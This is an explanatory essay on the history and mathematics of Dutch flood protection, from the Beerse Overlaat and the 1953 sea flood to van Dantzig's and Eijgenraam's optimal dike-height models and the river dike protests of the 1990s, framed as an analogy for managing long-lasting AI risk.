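# From flood prevention to living with water, and what it can teach about AI risk that may never end

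## How did the Dutch protect themselves from floods before the 1990s?

The Netherlands lies where the Rhine, the Meuse and the Scheldt run into the North Sea, and much of it is lower than the water around it. Should a society keep trying to prevent a danger that never goes away, or learn to live with it? People who think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask the same question, because some of them expect its risks to last for as long as anyone builds or runs powerful systems. If they are right, a plan for getting through one dangerous period is not enough, and it makes sense to look at how societies have handled a permanent hazard, one that people cannot remove and have to keep managing.

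Few countries have protected themselves from floods for longer than the Netherlands. About 60% of its land needs flood defences, according to *Waterveiligheid Begrippen begrijpen* (2017), a Dutch guide to flood-safety terms. Nine million people live on that land and earn 70% of the national product, and in places the water after a breach could stand more than five metres deep. Before the 1990s, the Dutch built dikes but also let some land flood. Until 1942, one of the main safety devices on the Meuse was a low stretch of riverbank where they deliberately let the river flood farmland. The popular account, in which the Dutch fought the water with ever higher dikes until the 1990s and then learned to live with it, omits this earlier practice.

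### Polders, dikes and water boards

A dike, which Americans call a levee, is an earthen bank that keeps a river or the sea off low land. Modern dikes have a core of sand under a thick layer of clay. A polder is a piece of low land surrounded by a dike. Ditches inside it collect surplus water, which pumps (windmills, in earlier centuries) lift into a canal or river. A dike ring is an area enclosed by a continuous line of dikes, dunes and high ground. People in the same ring depend on each other's stretch of dike, since a breach several villages away can flood their street.

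Water boards look after most of the flood defences. They are local public bodies, separate from the municipalities, with their own elections and taxes, and some are centuries old. Mergers have reduced their number from about 2,700 in the middle of the twentieth century to 21. Rijkswaterstaat, the national public works agency, dates from 1798, but for a long time it had little power over the dikes. *De ramp die geen ramp mocht heten* (Löffler, 2026), a history of the 1926 flood, describes how the agency recommended heights and strengths while hundreds of local boards built the dikes and raised the money. The rule was that whoever benefited paid, which in practice mostly meant the landowners.

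The Dutch can never finish protecting themselves from floods, partly because draining and diking the land lowers it. Drained peat shrinks and rots, drained clay settles, and dikes keep out the silt that floods used to leave behind. Land behind the dikes now sinks by up to 4 millimetres a year, depending on the place, and the sea off the Dutch coast rose by about 20 centimetres over the past century.

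In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician van Dantzig (1956) added up the sinking of the ground, the rise of the sea and the settling of the dike's crown. He estimated that a dike loses about 0.7 metres of height relative to the sea each century, a figure he called very uncertain. Because nobody can raise a dike by a few millimetres every year, he assumed that engineers would let it sink for a fixed period and then restore the lost height. If they waited until it had lost a whole metre, they would have to repeat the work about every 140 years, indefinitely. Ralph Schielen, a river adviser at the national agency Rijkswaterstaat, concludes in its *Living alongside rivers means living with water* (2026) that the Dutch could not live where they do without constant maintenance.

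### The Meuse before and after 1926

The low stretch of bank was the Beerse Overlaat, a spillway on the Brabant side of the river. It began when medieval landowners diked the left bank of the Meuse but left two sections open, and high water ran out through these gaps for about seven centuries, according to *Beschrijving van de provincie Noord-Brabant, deel 7*, an official description of the province's waterways.

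When the Meuse at the town of Grave rose to roughly 10 metres above the national datum (close to mean sea level), water began to pour into Brabant. Gunners at Grave fired two cannons, and farmers for miles around brought in their cattle. The water flowed west as a temporary second river, usually about a metre deep, and drained back into the Meuse near the city of 's-Hertogenbosch. Low guide dikes partly protected the villages on its route. The diversion took pressure off the dikes further downstream, many of them across the river in Gelderland. Brabant protested for generations about being flooded to protect its neighbours.

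In 1922 the national government gave in and raised the sill of the spillway by about half a metre. Sources disagree about how this affected the downstream dikes. Löffler writes that in extreme high water, more of the river now stayed in its main channel and pressed on them. According to the official *Beschrijving*, the spillway operated far less often after 1922 but carried as much water into Brabant as before when the river was very high. If the official account is right, the change can explain little of what happened next.

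The dike at Overasselt, on the Gelderland side, stood on sand, and engineers had known for years that it was weak. Rijkswaterstaat pressed for a higher dike, but the local polder district refused several times because its landowners could not afford it. The district asked the province and the state to help. In mid-December 1925 its board heard that no help was coming and that it should get on with the work. One member, who lived behind the dike, answered that he still slept soundly there.

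The dike broke early on the morning of 31 December 1925. Water up to four metres deep covered the land between the Meuse and the Waal, the largest branch of the Rhine, and took months to drain. More breaches followed along the Meuse, the Rhine and the IJssel as the rivers peaked in the first days of January. The Rhine's flow reached about 12,600 cubic metres a second at Lobith, where it enters the country. Thousands of people had to leave their homes. Officially nobody drowned, though local newspapers reported one death during a rescue in Limburg. The prime minister, Hendrikus Colijn, refused to call the flood a disaster, and the state gave little aid.

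The engineering response was much more generous. By July 1926 the government had a report on how to get large flows down the Meuse faster, and parliament voted the first money in 1929. Work started in 1931, after all the provinces and water boards had promised their shares. Workers cut off most of the river's bends downstream of Grave so that water ran more directly to the sea, and raised and thickened the dikes on both banks. In 1942 they closed the Beerse Overlaat with a full-height dike. The *Beschrijving* considers this the scheme's crowning achievement, because it ended the threat of flooding in north-east Brabant and allowed farmers to cultivate the region fully for the first time.

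The scheme met its own goal. The country's main rivers have had no major dike breach since 1926, and no river dike broke even in the high water of 1993 and 1995.

### The sea flood of 1953 and the Delta Works

The next disaster came from the sea on the night of 31 January 1953, when a north-westerly storm and a spring tide together raised the North Sea far above any level on record. The flood broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Van Dantzig reports that it covered over 150,000 hectares, destroyed about 9,000 buildings and damaged 38,000, and caused a total loss of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders. *Waterveiligheid Begrippen begrijpen* puts the flooded area at 400,000 hectares, but Van Dantzig's figures are probably safer to use because they came from A. G. Maris, the engineer who chaired the official inquiry.

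That inquiry, the Delta Commission, began work within weeks. The south-west was then a set of islands and peninsulas between wide arms of the sea, with dikes along every shore. Raising all of them would have been slow and expensive. The commission instead proposed to dam the sea arms at their mouths, which would shorten the coastline by 700 kilometres and leave the old dikes behind the new dams. Two entrances had to stay open for ships to Rotterdam and Antwerp, so the dikes along those would be raised. This proposal was the Delta Plan, and the structures built under it are the Delta Works. After protests from fishermen and environmentalists, the Eastern Scheldt got a barrier that shuts only in storms instead of the solid dam the commission had wanted. Builders finished the last major structure, a movable barrier in the waterway to Rotterdam, in 1997.

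The economist Jan Tinbergen worked out the costs and benefits of the dams in 1954. Bos and Zwaneveld (2017), in *Cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management and water governance in the Netherlands*, put the investment at 7.4% of one year's national income. Tinbergen found the dams both cheaper and safer than raising the dikes. After he subtracted side benefits such as new land and shorter journeys, the remaining cost was about equal to the material damage of the 1953 flood.

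### What 1/1,250 a year means

Until the 1930s or so, Dutch engineers built a dike to withstand the highest flood anyone had measured at that spot. This works until a higher one arrives, as it did in 1953. The Delta Commission wanted a standard that did not depend on what had happened to occur so far, and it used the exceedance probability: the chance that the water rises above a given level in any one year. The authorities choose a probability, statisticians estimate the water level that goes with it, and engineers build a dike that can hold that level. (Choosing the probability takes a calculation of its own, which weighs the cost of a higher dike against the losses it would avert.)

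The choice of standard for the rivers was partly political. In 1956 the responsible minister chose 1/3,000 a year for the Rhine, which then meant a flow of 18,000 cubic metres a second at Lobith. The dike works that followed met so much resistance that a later minister appointed a committee to review the standard. It recommended 1/1,250 a year, with a flow of 16,500 cubic metres a second, and the government agreed in 1978. In 1993 another committee kept the 1/1,250 but lowered the estimate of the corresponding flow to 15,000. A standard's probability can therefore stay the same for decades while the water level derived from it changes with each new estimate.

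For a long time these standards were only policy. Parliament made them law in the Flood Defences Act, published in the official gazette as *Wet op de waterkering* (1996). An annex sets a single standard for each of 55 dike rings, and these standards held until 2017. The last column below is calculated from them.

| Standard per year | Where it mainly applied | Dike rings | Chance of exceedance in 70 years |
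|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Central Holland and the North Holland coast | 4 | 0.7% |
| 1/4,000 | The rest of the coast | 16 | 1.7% |
| 1/2,000 | Between the coast and the great rivers | 15 | 3.4% |
| 1/1,250 | Along the Rhine and the Meuse | 20 | 5.4% |

Under a standard of 1/1,250 a year, the chance of water rising higher than the dike has to hold is 1 in 1,250 every year, whatever happened the year before. The standard therefore doesn't guarantee 1,250 years without such high water. The probability of getting through one year without it is 1 − 1/1,250, or 0.9992. For 70 years in a row, about a lifetime, the probability is 0.9992⁷⁰, or roughly 0.946. Someone who spends a whole life beside the Rhine therefore has about a 5% chance of seeing water that high at some point.

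The same person's chance of being flooded may be higher or lower than 5%. Flood probability is the chance that, in a given year, a defence fails for any reason and the land behind it floods. A dike with some height to spare may survive water above its design level. It may also fail well below that level, because water seeping underneath has washed out the sand or because a soaked slope slides. Long dikes are more likely to fail this way than short ones, since they have more places for a weak spot. Parliament knew that the exceedance probability was a stand-in. The 1996 Act already provided for replacing it with a flood probability, but the change took another two decades.

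Sinking land also reduces the protection a dike gives. By van Dantzig's figures for Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, each extra 25 centimetres of height halves the yearly chance that the water will rise above it. If his figure of 0.7 metres of sinking per century is right, a sea dike that meets the 1/10,000 standard today would, without upkeep, meet only a standard of about 1/1,400 in a hundred years.

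### Risk, prevention and resilience

The standards differ so much from place to place because floods would do more harm in some places than in others. Flood risk combines the probability of a flood with the harm it would do, and the Dutch usually calculate it by multiplying the two. A sea flood in Holland would strike millions of people at short notice and leave salt in the fields. High water on the Rhine can be seen days ahead, and fewer people live in its path. A river flood can therefore be more likely than a sea flood and still carry the same risk.

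There are therefore two ways to reduce the risk. Prevention makes a flood less likely, while resilience limits the harm a flood does and speeds recovery, for instance through evacuation plans or houses built on mounds. *Waterveiligheid Begrippen begrijpen* classes both dike reinforcement and river widening as prevention, even though widening can look like a concession to the water. Both make overtopping less likely by increasing the distance between the water and the top of the dike. Engineers can add half a metre to that distance by raising the dike or by giving the river enough room to run half a metre lower.

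By these definitions, the Beerse Overlaat involved both prevention and resilience. It was prevention for Gelderland, where it kept the water off the dikes. The people of north-east Brabant had to be resilient, relying on guide dikes, warning shots and moving their cattle in time. In the Limburg part of the Meuse valley, which had no continuous dikes, families kept their stores and furniture upstairs, and some houses had a boat to get around the village.

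The big works of the twentieth century made such habits unnecessary in one region after another, and little replaced them. Even the emergency provisions of the 1996 Act concern the defences. The minister must warn the dike managers and the provinces when dangerously high water is coming, and the managers must hold drills to practise saving the dike.

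## How high should a dike be if no height is safe?

Dike managers hold drills because water can rise above any dike they have. Dutch engineers accepted this around 1940, more than a decade before the great sea flood and half a century before the policy changes of the 1990s.

### Floods without an upper limit

In a 1920 report, an official committee assumed that the highest surge wind had ever raised at Hook of Holland, 2.80 metres, was the highest possible. It concluded that the coast had to be ready for water 3.40 metres above the national datum. Pieter Wemelsfelder, an engineer at Rijkswaterstaat, undermined this reasoning in 1939. Voorendt (2015) recounts in *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* that Wemelsfelder took fifty years of tide readings from Hook of Holland, 35,287 high waters in all, and left out roughly the lower half. For the rest, he counted how many times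 a year, on average, the water had passed each level, in steps of 10 centimetres. When he plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the points lay close to a straight line.

A straight line on such a plot means that each equal increase in height cuts the frequency by the same factor. The frequency never reaches zero, so the line has no highest point. Wemelsfelder extended the line beyond the highest recorded level of 3.28 metres. He found that engineers had to design a structure for 4.08 metres to be 90% sure it would hold.

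The government then appointed a Storm-Flood Committee, which concluded that the height of a flood has no absolute upper limit. Van Dantzig explained that this was a practical statement, because a limit of 40 metres would be no more useful to a dike builder than no limit at all. He therefore called "flood prevention", a phrase in the title of his own paper, somewhat misleading.

The committee proposed designing dikes for water levels with a 1 in 300 chance of occurring each year, about 4 metres at Hook of Holland. It reported in 1942 that most dikes in the northern part of the delta were unreliable. In 1946 a secret Rijkswaterstaat document listed almost 60 kilometres of substandard dike in Zeeland, with some spots 1.30 metres too low. The 1953 flood reached 3.85 metres at Hook of Holland, below the committee's proposed design level.

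Wemelsfelder wrote later that year, in *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood*, that work to restore safety had already begun but the storm came before the country was ready. Voorendt cites the historian van der Ham, who judges more harshly that Rijkswaterstaat, the water boards and the local authorities knew how bad the dikes were and did too little. The war explains part of the delay, but the reports of 1942 and 1946 make van der Ham's view hard to dismiss.

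Knowing that no height is safe also changes how we interpret a flood record. In *On the Use of Frequency Curves of Stormfloods*, Wemelsfelder later calculated the chance that the water would exceed a given level over periods of up to a thousand years. The water exceeds the level of a "thousand-year flood" once in a thousand years on average, and there is a 63% chance that it will do so within any given thousand years. The 1953 flood was exceptional for a single year but quite normal as the highest in fifty years. Over a thousand years, there is a 97% chance of a higher flood.

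Wemelsfelder thought a thousand years was the right period for a whole community. Individual structures last 50 to 150 years, he argued, but together they form one continuous defence against a constant threat.

By 1953, Dutch experts had treated flooding as a permanent hazard for some twenty years, but they had not concluded that the country should rely less on dikes. If no dike can stop every flood, somebody has to decide how much safety is worth paying for. In October of that year, the director of the Delft hydraulic laboratory put that question to van Dantzig and his colleagues at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam.

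### The cheapest height

A higher dike costs more to build but lets the water in less often. Van Dantzig looked for the height with the lowest combined cost of building and flooding. He simplified the problem to one polder with a dike of equal height all round. The height in his model is the water level at which the dike may break, which can be lower than its crown. He assumed that everything in the polder is lost if the water rises above that level, and nothing otherwise.

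Suppose the builders raise the dike by X metres. Let p₀ be the chance, in any one year, that the water exceeds the dike's present height. Wemelsfelder's straight line then gives the chance after the work:

p₀ e^(−αX)

Here e is about 2.718, and α (alpha) is the rate at which the chance falls with height. If α is 2.6 per metre, each extra 27 centimetres of height halves the chance.

The work costs a fixed amount I₀ to start, plus k guilders for every metre:

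I₀ + kX

Let V be the value of everything a flood would destroy. The average loss per year is the chance of a flood times V. This loss continues for ever, so van Dantzig treated it as an insurance problem. He asked how large a fund the country would need today for the interest to cover the average loss in every future year. At an interest rate of δ (delta) percent, the fund has to be 100/δ times the yearly loss, or 25 times at 4%:

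L = 100 p₀ V e^(−αX) / δ

The total to be kept as low as possible is the building cost plus this fund:

I₀ + kX + 100 p₀ V e^(−αX) / δ

If the dike is too low, one more centimetre saves more than it costs. If it is too high, the last centimetre cost more than it saved. At the cheapest height the two are equal, and calculus finds that point by setting the derivative with respect to X to zero:

k = 100 p₀ V α e^(−αX) / δ

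Solving this for X gives the optimal heightening, where ln is the natural logarithm:

X = (1/α) ln(100 p₀ V α / (δk))

The fixed cost I₀ has dropped out, so it can affect whether the work is worth doing, but not how high the dike should then be. Putting X back into the expression for the chance of a flood gives an optimal chance of δk/(100αV), which is the form that the textbook page TU Delft's *Optimization Example* presents. Since p₀ is not in this result, the present danger affects how much height must be added, but not how safe the polder should end up. The optimal chance is smaller where there is more to lose and larger where extra height is expensive or interest is high, but it is never zero.

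Van Dantzig applied his method to Central Holland, the dike ring that contains much of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. He had only rough estimates for most of the inputs, so he took the most unfavourable value he considered realistic for each:

| Symbol | Meaning | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Yearly chance of water above the present 4.25 metres | 0.0038, or 1 in 263 |
| α | Rate at which the chance falls with height | 2.6 per metre |
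| V | Value of what a flood would destroy | 20 billion guilders (10 billion, doubled) |
| k | Cost of each extra metre | 42 million guilders |
| δ′ | Interest rate minus growth of wealth | 2% a year |
| η | Sinking of the dike relative to the sea | 1 metre a century |
| T | Time between renewals | 75 years |

With these figures and an interest rate of 4%, the simple formula gives a heightening of 1.83 metres. The chance of a flood falls to about 1 in 31,000 a year.

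### Growing wealth and sinking land

The simple formula leaves out two changes that van Dantzig expected to continue for centuries. The first is that the country behind the dike gets richer. If wealth grows by γ (gamma) percent a year, so does the loss in a flood, while discounting reduces the weight of future losses by δ (delta) percent a year. The effective discount rate is therefore the difference, δ′ = δ − γ. Van Dantzig put interest at 3.5 to 4.5% and growth at 1.5 to 2.5%. With 4% interest and 2% growth, the effective rate is 2%, so the fund for future floods has to be twice as large as without growth. This raises the optimal heightening to 2.10 metres.

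The second change is the sinking of the dike relative to the sea, by η (eta) metres a century. It makes the yearly chance of a flood grow exponentially, at a rate β = αη, until the builders restore the lost height at the end of each period of T centuries. The cost of these renewals hardly depends on the first heightening, so, like I₀, it does not affect the optimum. He added up the expected losses over one period, during which the danger climbs, and then over all later periods. The result, with δ′ and β expressed per century, is:

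X = (1/α) ln C, where C = (100 p₀ V α / k) × (1 − e^(−(δ′−β)T)) / ((δ′−β)(1 − e^(−δ′T)))

For Central Holland, β is 2.6 × 1 = 2.6 and δ′ is 2. The first factor of C is about 470 and the second about 1.22, so C is roughly 574. Its logarithm is 6.35, and dividing by 2.6 gives 2.44 metres. Raising the existing 4.25-metre dike by that amount gives a height of 6.69 metres. Van Dantzig's paper gives 6.73 metres. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, also calculated 2.44 metres from these inputs and attributed the difference to rounding.

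Van Dantzig did not expect all his pessimistic values to be right at once. He wrote that several reasonable combinations of values gave about 6 metres as a sufficiently safe height.

### Counting lives

The 20 billion guilders in the table are twice the material loss. Van Dantzig doubled the loss to allow for human lives and other things without a price, but he was not comfortable with any way of accounting for them. He considered looking at what the state spent to save lives elsewhere, for example by removing unguarded railway crossings, but the state spent large sums on dangers that appealed to the public imagination and refused small sums for others.

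The logarithm in the formula made the problem worse. Any sum per life that seemed acceptable as a general rule would raise the dike by a barely perceptible amount. Adding 3% to V, for instance, makes it 1 centimetre higher. He thought it absurd to answer for thousands of lives with a centimetre of clay. Doubling the loss adds 27 centimetres, but it also puts a price on each life that he considered far too high to use as a norm elsewhere. For the 1953 flood, with 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage and 1,800 deaths, it works out at about a million guilders per person. (His paper prints 100,000, apparently a slip.)

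The factor also had to cover what Van Dantzig called the value of control. People would rather spend a million guilders on a dike than lose a million in a flood, because a flood also brings disorganisation, disease and shock, possibly at the worst moment, such as during a war. He held that mathematics, statistics and economics could not determine the factor and that the responsible authorities had to choose it.

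### Six metres or five

The authorities chose a lower height than van Dantzig wanted. In the final version of the calculation, which he wrote with his colleague J. Kriens for the Delta Commission, the optimum was again about 6 metres at Hook of Holland, with a yearly chance of 1 in 125,000. The commission settled on 5 metres and 1 in 10,000.

According to Voorendt, the 5 metres came first from physical reasoning. In 1953 the moon could have raised a higher tide, the storm could have taken a more dangerous track, and the surge could have peaked at the same time as the tide. Together with a possible resonance of the sea basin, these would have added 1.15 metres to the 3.85 metres that occurred. The commission also considered a lifetime chance of about 1% of dying in a flood tolerable, and matched this to a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

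The commission also rejected van Dantzig's doubling. It thought he exaggerated by counting everything as lost once the water passed the design level, because a well-built dike has some strength to spare. Eijgenraam reports that the commission guessed a flood would be 12.5 times rarer than water above the design level. If so, its 5-metre dike already met van Dantzig's standard of 1 in 125,000. Van Dantzig was not persuaded and said the commission would one day regret setting so low a standard.

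Later evidence supports the commission's estimate of the water level, but the dikes often lacked the spare strength it had assumed. In 2014 Henk Jan Verhagen of Delft University of Technology analysed 150 years of storm surges and found that the level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 was about 4.84 metres, close to the commission's figure. But according to the TU Delft textbook, river dikes designed to a 1 in 1,250 standard often had a flood probability of around 1 in 100 a year because of weaknesses in the soil. Neither side in the 1950s had included that kind of failure in the calculation.

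### Why the chance of flooding should keep falling

For half a century, analysts in the Netherlands used van Dantzig's formula. Carel Eijgenraam, an economist at the national bureau for economic policy analysis, found a mistake in it when he was assessing a plan for the rivers. Van Dantzig had worked out how much to raise a dike but not when, since in 1953 it obviously had to be done immediately. He then assumed that each later renewal would return the dike to the same yearly chance of flooding.

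A fixed chance of flooding cannot be optimal in a growing economy. As wealth grows, each flood destroys more, so the expected loss keeps rising while the price of another metre of dike stays the same. Van Dantzig accounted for all future growth in wealth in the first heightening and left later generations to make up only for the sinking. If those generations applied his formula again, they would find that they should build higher than he had planned.

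Eijgenraam replaced the fixed probability with a fixed band for the expected yearly loss. The loss rises as the dike sinks and wealth grows. When it reaches the top of the band, it is time to build, and the work should bring the loss down to the bottom. At the top, the first year's reduction in expected loss equals a year's interest on the cost of the work. This is like restocking a warehouse: when supplies fall to a set level, the manager orders enough to fill the shelves, and the higher the fixed cost of an order, the longer the wait between orders. For dikes, the wait is often around fifty years, according to TU Delft. For a storm surge barrier, which has a high fixed cost, it can be almost a hundred.

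The chance of flooding then rises slowly between dike improvements and drops suddenly with each one, so its graph looks like the teeth of a saw. Because the damage per flood keeps growing, its peaks and low points both have to fall over time to keep the expected loss within its band.

Eijgenraam recalculated the dike heightening for Central Holland with van Dantzig's pessimistic inputs. The first heightening hardly changed, at 2.36 metres. But the builders would have to add 129 centimetres every 73 years, instead of the 75 centimetres every 75 years that van Dantzig had planned. About 73 of the 129 centimetres make up for sinking, and the other 56 keep pace with growing wealth. In 1953 the highest acceptable chance of flooding was 1 in 4,150 a year. By the end of the first 73-year period, wealth growing at 2% a year would have more than quadrupled the damage from a flood, so the highest acceptable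 chance would be about 1 in 18,000 a year.

In the fifty years after 1953, the sea at Hook of Holland rose at about 22 centimetres a century relative to the land, much less than the metre in van Dantzig's pessimistic case. The economy grew by about 3.8% a year, almost twice his figure. These two errors nearly cancelled out. Eijgenraam estimates that the expected loss grew by 4.4% a year, against 4.6% in the pessimistic case. Most of this increase came from economic growth rather than the rising sea.

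The model also shows how much a wrong guess about the future would cost. For the Alblasserwaard and Vijfheerenlanden, a low-lying dike ring east of Rotterdam, Eijgenraam calculated that the dikes should be raised by 61 centimetres if the water was expected to rise at a moderate rate. If it then rose slowly, 46 centimetres would have been enough. The mistake would add only 6% to the total cost, because the extra height makes the area safer in the meantime and postpones the next round of work. He thought building too low would probably be the more expensive mistake, and advised investing somewhat earlier than the formula indicates.

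In some places, building ever higher dikes may eventually become unaffordable. A higher dike needs a wider base, so each centimetre costs slightly more than the one before. In Central Holland, the cost of keeping up with the water therefore grows by about 0.4% a year, which a growing economy can easily afford. For two other dike rings, the cost grew by 1.85% a year in a high climate scenario, faster than the economy was expected to grow in most scenarios of the time. If wealth behind a dike grows more slowly than the cost of raising it, protection takes up a rising share of local income. In that case, Eijgenraam wrote, the government should seriously consider abandoning the area.

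For twenty ordinary dike rings along the Rhine, he found optimal chances ranging from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 30,000 a year, while the legal standards were all either 1 in 1,250 or 1 in 2,000. The standards that replaced these in 2017 drew on a later version of the model, set out in *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention*. Den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025) point out in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* that Dutch law does not make the new standards change over time either, although the optimum changes.

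### What van Dantzig doubted

Eijgenraam's correction kept van Dantzig's framework of adding up building costs and expected losses, discounting the future, and choosing the dike height with the lowest total. Van Dantzig had doubts about that framework. Using the flood research as his example, he said in the lecture *De verantwoordelijkheden van de statisticus* (van Dantzig, 1953) that statisticians always have to compromise between their mathematical and their social conscience, because if they followed only the mathematical one, they could hardly ever apply theory to a practical problem.

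One of his doubts concerned the interest rate. No market sets a rate for investments that last for centuries, and he found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on a rate that happened to apply in the 1950s. He used such a rate for lack of anything better. The choice matters a good deal because the optimal chance of flooding is almost proportional to the rate. In an example of Eijgenraam's, the optimal chance of flooding for a dike ring is 1 in 3,500 at a discount rate of 4% and 1 in 2,000 at 7%, with everything else unchanged.

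Van Dantzig also questioned whether an average is the right thing to minimise. With the pessimistic inputs, a 6-metre dike leaves a chance of about 1 in 25,000 a year of losing 20 billion guilders, which averages to 800,000 guilders a year. But almost every year the actual loss will be nothing, and in one year it may be the full 20 billion. An insurer can work with averages because it covers thousands of separate risks, so good years for some customers offset bad years for others. A country has only a few polders like Central Holland. Van Dantzig admitted that there might not be enough comparable risks to justify using the average, and that it ignores how widely the outcomes are spread. He kept it mainly for simplicity.

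Van Dantzig's most serious reservation was about floods too large to recover from. The more land a flood takes, the fewer resources remain to move and feed people, find them work and reclaim the land. The loss therefore grows faster than the flooded area. Van Dantzig drew a curve of the loss against the area flooded, with a sharp break at some unknown point. At that point, what is left of the country can no longer reclaim all the lost land. Beyond it, the curve levels off towards a maximum at which national existence becomes impossible.

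Van Dantzig's formula does not cover that part of the curve. He had assumed that people would repair the dike within a year and that there would then be as much to protect as before. These assumptions let him add up losses over an endless series of years. An irrecoverable loss, the kind some people fear from advanced AI, would end the series because there would be no rebuilding. He thought it hardly possible to estimate either the probability of such a flood or the loss it would cause, and wrote that nothing more could be said about it at the time.

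## What made the Dutch turn from higher dikes to wider rivers?

In van Dantzig's formula, the only cost of raising a dike is the money spent on the work, not the houses, trees and views that a bigger dike destroys. People along the Rhine and the Meuse cared about these losses, and no river dike had broken there since 1926. Their protests delayed the strengthening of the river dikes for about twenty years.

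### Protests along the dikes

The demand for stronger river dikes first came from the region itself. In January 1954 the province of Gelderland asked the minister for safe design rules like those the Delta Commission was preparing for the coast. But the Delta Works took so much of the budget that the river works made little progress until the 1970s. By then the memory of the 1953 flood was fading, according to *The Dutch Rhine branches in the Anthropocene* (Mosselman, 2022), written by a river engineer who worked on the Room for the River programme.

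Higher dikes also had to be wider, and many houses stood on or against the old ones. In 1974 many people in Brakel, a village on the Waal, lost their homes to the dike works. A later government study, Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Toetsing uitgangspunten rivierdijkversterkingen* (1993), describes this as the low point. Elsewhere historic farms disappeared, and walls of asphalt and concrete replaced grass slopes. Environmental History Resources' *Dutch river defences in historical perspective* reports that the water authorities ignored the protests and argued that safety was worth the loss of landscape.

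The government responded in 1975 by appointing the committee whose advice lowered the river standard from 1/3,000 to 1/1,250 a year. The committee also wanted engineers to design each stretch of dike more carefully to spare houses and trees, and to consult residents early. Breusers and Vis (1994), in *Policy analysis of river-dike improvement in the Netherlands*, conclude that these recommendations had little effect in practice.

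The committee had reduced the flow that the Rhine dikes had to withstand from 18,000 to 16,500 cubic metres a second, so everyone expected the design water levels to fall. But when Rijkswaterstaat recalculated them in 1984, it found that they had to rise by 0.4 to 0.9 metres on the Waal and its downstream continuation, the Merwede. The earlier calculations had assumed too smooth a riverbed. During the high water of 1982 to 1984, engineers had measured large sand dunes on the bottom, which slow the river and raise its level. Dikes that had recently been raised, including the one at Brakel, were now too low again. The protests flared up and decisions stalled. In 1991 parliament demanded that the weakest dikes, those below a standard of 1/500, be ready before 2000.

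### The Eastern Scheldt and the Stork Plan

Opponents of the dike works could point to the Eastern Scheldt, where protests had already led the government to choose a movable barrier over a solid dam. The Rijkswaterstaat department in charge had insisted that only a solid dam would be safe, but Joop den Uyl's left-wing cabinet pressed the engineers for a design that would preserve the tide, and chose the barrier in 1976. It cost about €2.5 billion, more than all the other Delta Works together, and still weakened the tide enough for the estuary's sandbanks to start shrinking. The cabinet had kept the flood safety standard and paid more to meet it in a way that protected birds and shellfish.

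In 1986, six civil servants working in their spare time entered an ideas competition with Plan Ooievaar, the Stork Plan. The black stork was one of the species that had disappeared from the river landscape as farming intensified. Mosselman describes the plan as a proposal to lower flood levels by giving the river more space instead of raising the dikes. It won a landscape architecture prize, but flood policy did not change.

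### What the 1993 committee chose

In July 1992 the protests led the minister to announce another review. The Boertien committee, named after its chairman, supervised it. The research laboratory Delft Hydraulics and the European branch of RAND, an American policy institute, did the work in about five months. Of the 570 kilometres of river dike they reviewed, 370 still needed improvement.

Lowering the safety standard seemed an obvious way to spare the landscape. The researchers estimated what this would achieve, and compared it with a lower estimate of the river's flow and with more careful designs:

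| Standard and design | Dikes to improve | Landscape, natural and cultural values preserved | Cost of the works (million guilders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,250, flow of 16,500 m³/s | 370 km | 75% | 870 |
| 1/500 | 320 km | 79% | 770 |
| 1/200 | 270 km | 84% | 640 |
| 1/1,250, flow of 15,000 m³/s | 350 km | 79% | 780 |
| The same, sparing half of the difficult spots | 350 km | 89% | 1,055 |
| The same, sparing almost all of them | 350 km | 98% | 1,655 |

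A lower standard would have saved little, because most of the dikes that were high enough were too weak and needed work anyway. According to Breusers and Vis, lowering the standard from 1/1,250 to 1/200 a year would cut the cost of the works by 230 million guilders but add 6.2 billion to the expected flood damage. On economic grounds alone, the best standard was about 1/10,000 a year, much stricter than the existing one.

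The committee therefore kept the 1/1,250 standard, lowered the design flow to 15,000 and advised the minister to spare half of the difficult spots. These spots had something valuable on both sides of the dike, such as old houses on one side and a former river channel on the other. Steel sheet piles or concrete walls could keep the dike narrow there, but would cost about a third more. The government followed this advice closely.

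The researchers had also considered lowering the water by reopening old spillways, storing water in basins, dredging the main channel or digging away the floodplains, the low land between the river and its dikes. They found only the last of these promising, and even then long stretches of dike would need strengthening. Living Rivers, a plan by the World Wildlife Fund, also included digging away the floodplains.

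Mosselman's account differs from the original documents on how close the Netherlands came to changing its policy at this point. He writes that the review showed more space for the river could be a feasible alternative, but that the change seemed too drastic. Breusers and Vis write that none of the measures, alone or combined, appeared feasible as an alternative to dike improvement. Their version is probably more reliable on what the minister was told, because Breusers helped lead the study and they wrote within about a year of it. In 1993, the government considered river widening but chose better-designed dikes.

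### The high water of 1993 and 1995

In December of that year the Meuse peaked at 3,120 cubic metres a second and badly damaged the undiked parts of Limburg. A second committee under Boertien recommended deepening the riverbed, with some room for nature, and building dikes only where that was not enough. It reported in December 1994, weeks before the next high water.

This time the Meuse peaked lower, at 2,870 cubic metres a second, but the water stayed high for longer and caused more trouble downstream. Villages such as Itteren and Borgharen flooded. The Rhine reached about 12,000 cubic metres a second. The dikes near Nijmegen began to show signs of instability, and the authorities ordered an evacuation on 31 January 1995 (Rădulescu, Leendertse and Arts, 2021, Environment & Society Portal). About 250,000 people left the river area. Ralph Schielen told Rijkswaterstaat that it was "touch and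 go" at Ochten, a village on the Waal. No main dike failed, and after a few days people could go home.

In 1995 the Rhine's flow reached 12,000 cubic metres per second, less than the 12,600 of 1926 and only four-fifths of the new, lower design flow. Dikes that met the standard should have withstood it. But part of the strengthening programme was still unfinished, which is why, according to Mosselman, so many people had to leave. The protests had contributed to the delay. The most direct lesson of 1995 was that the country should finish strengthening its dikes.

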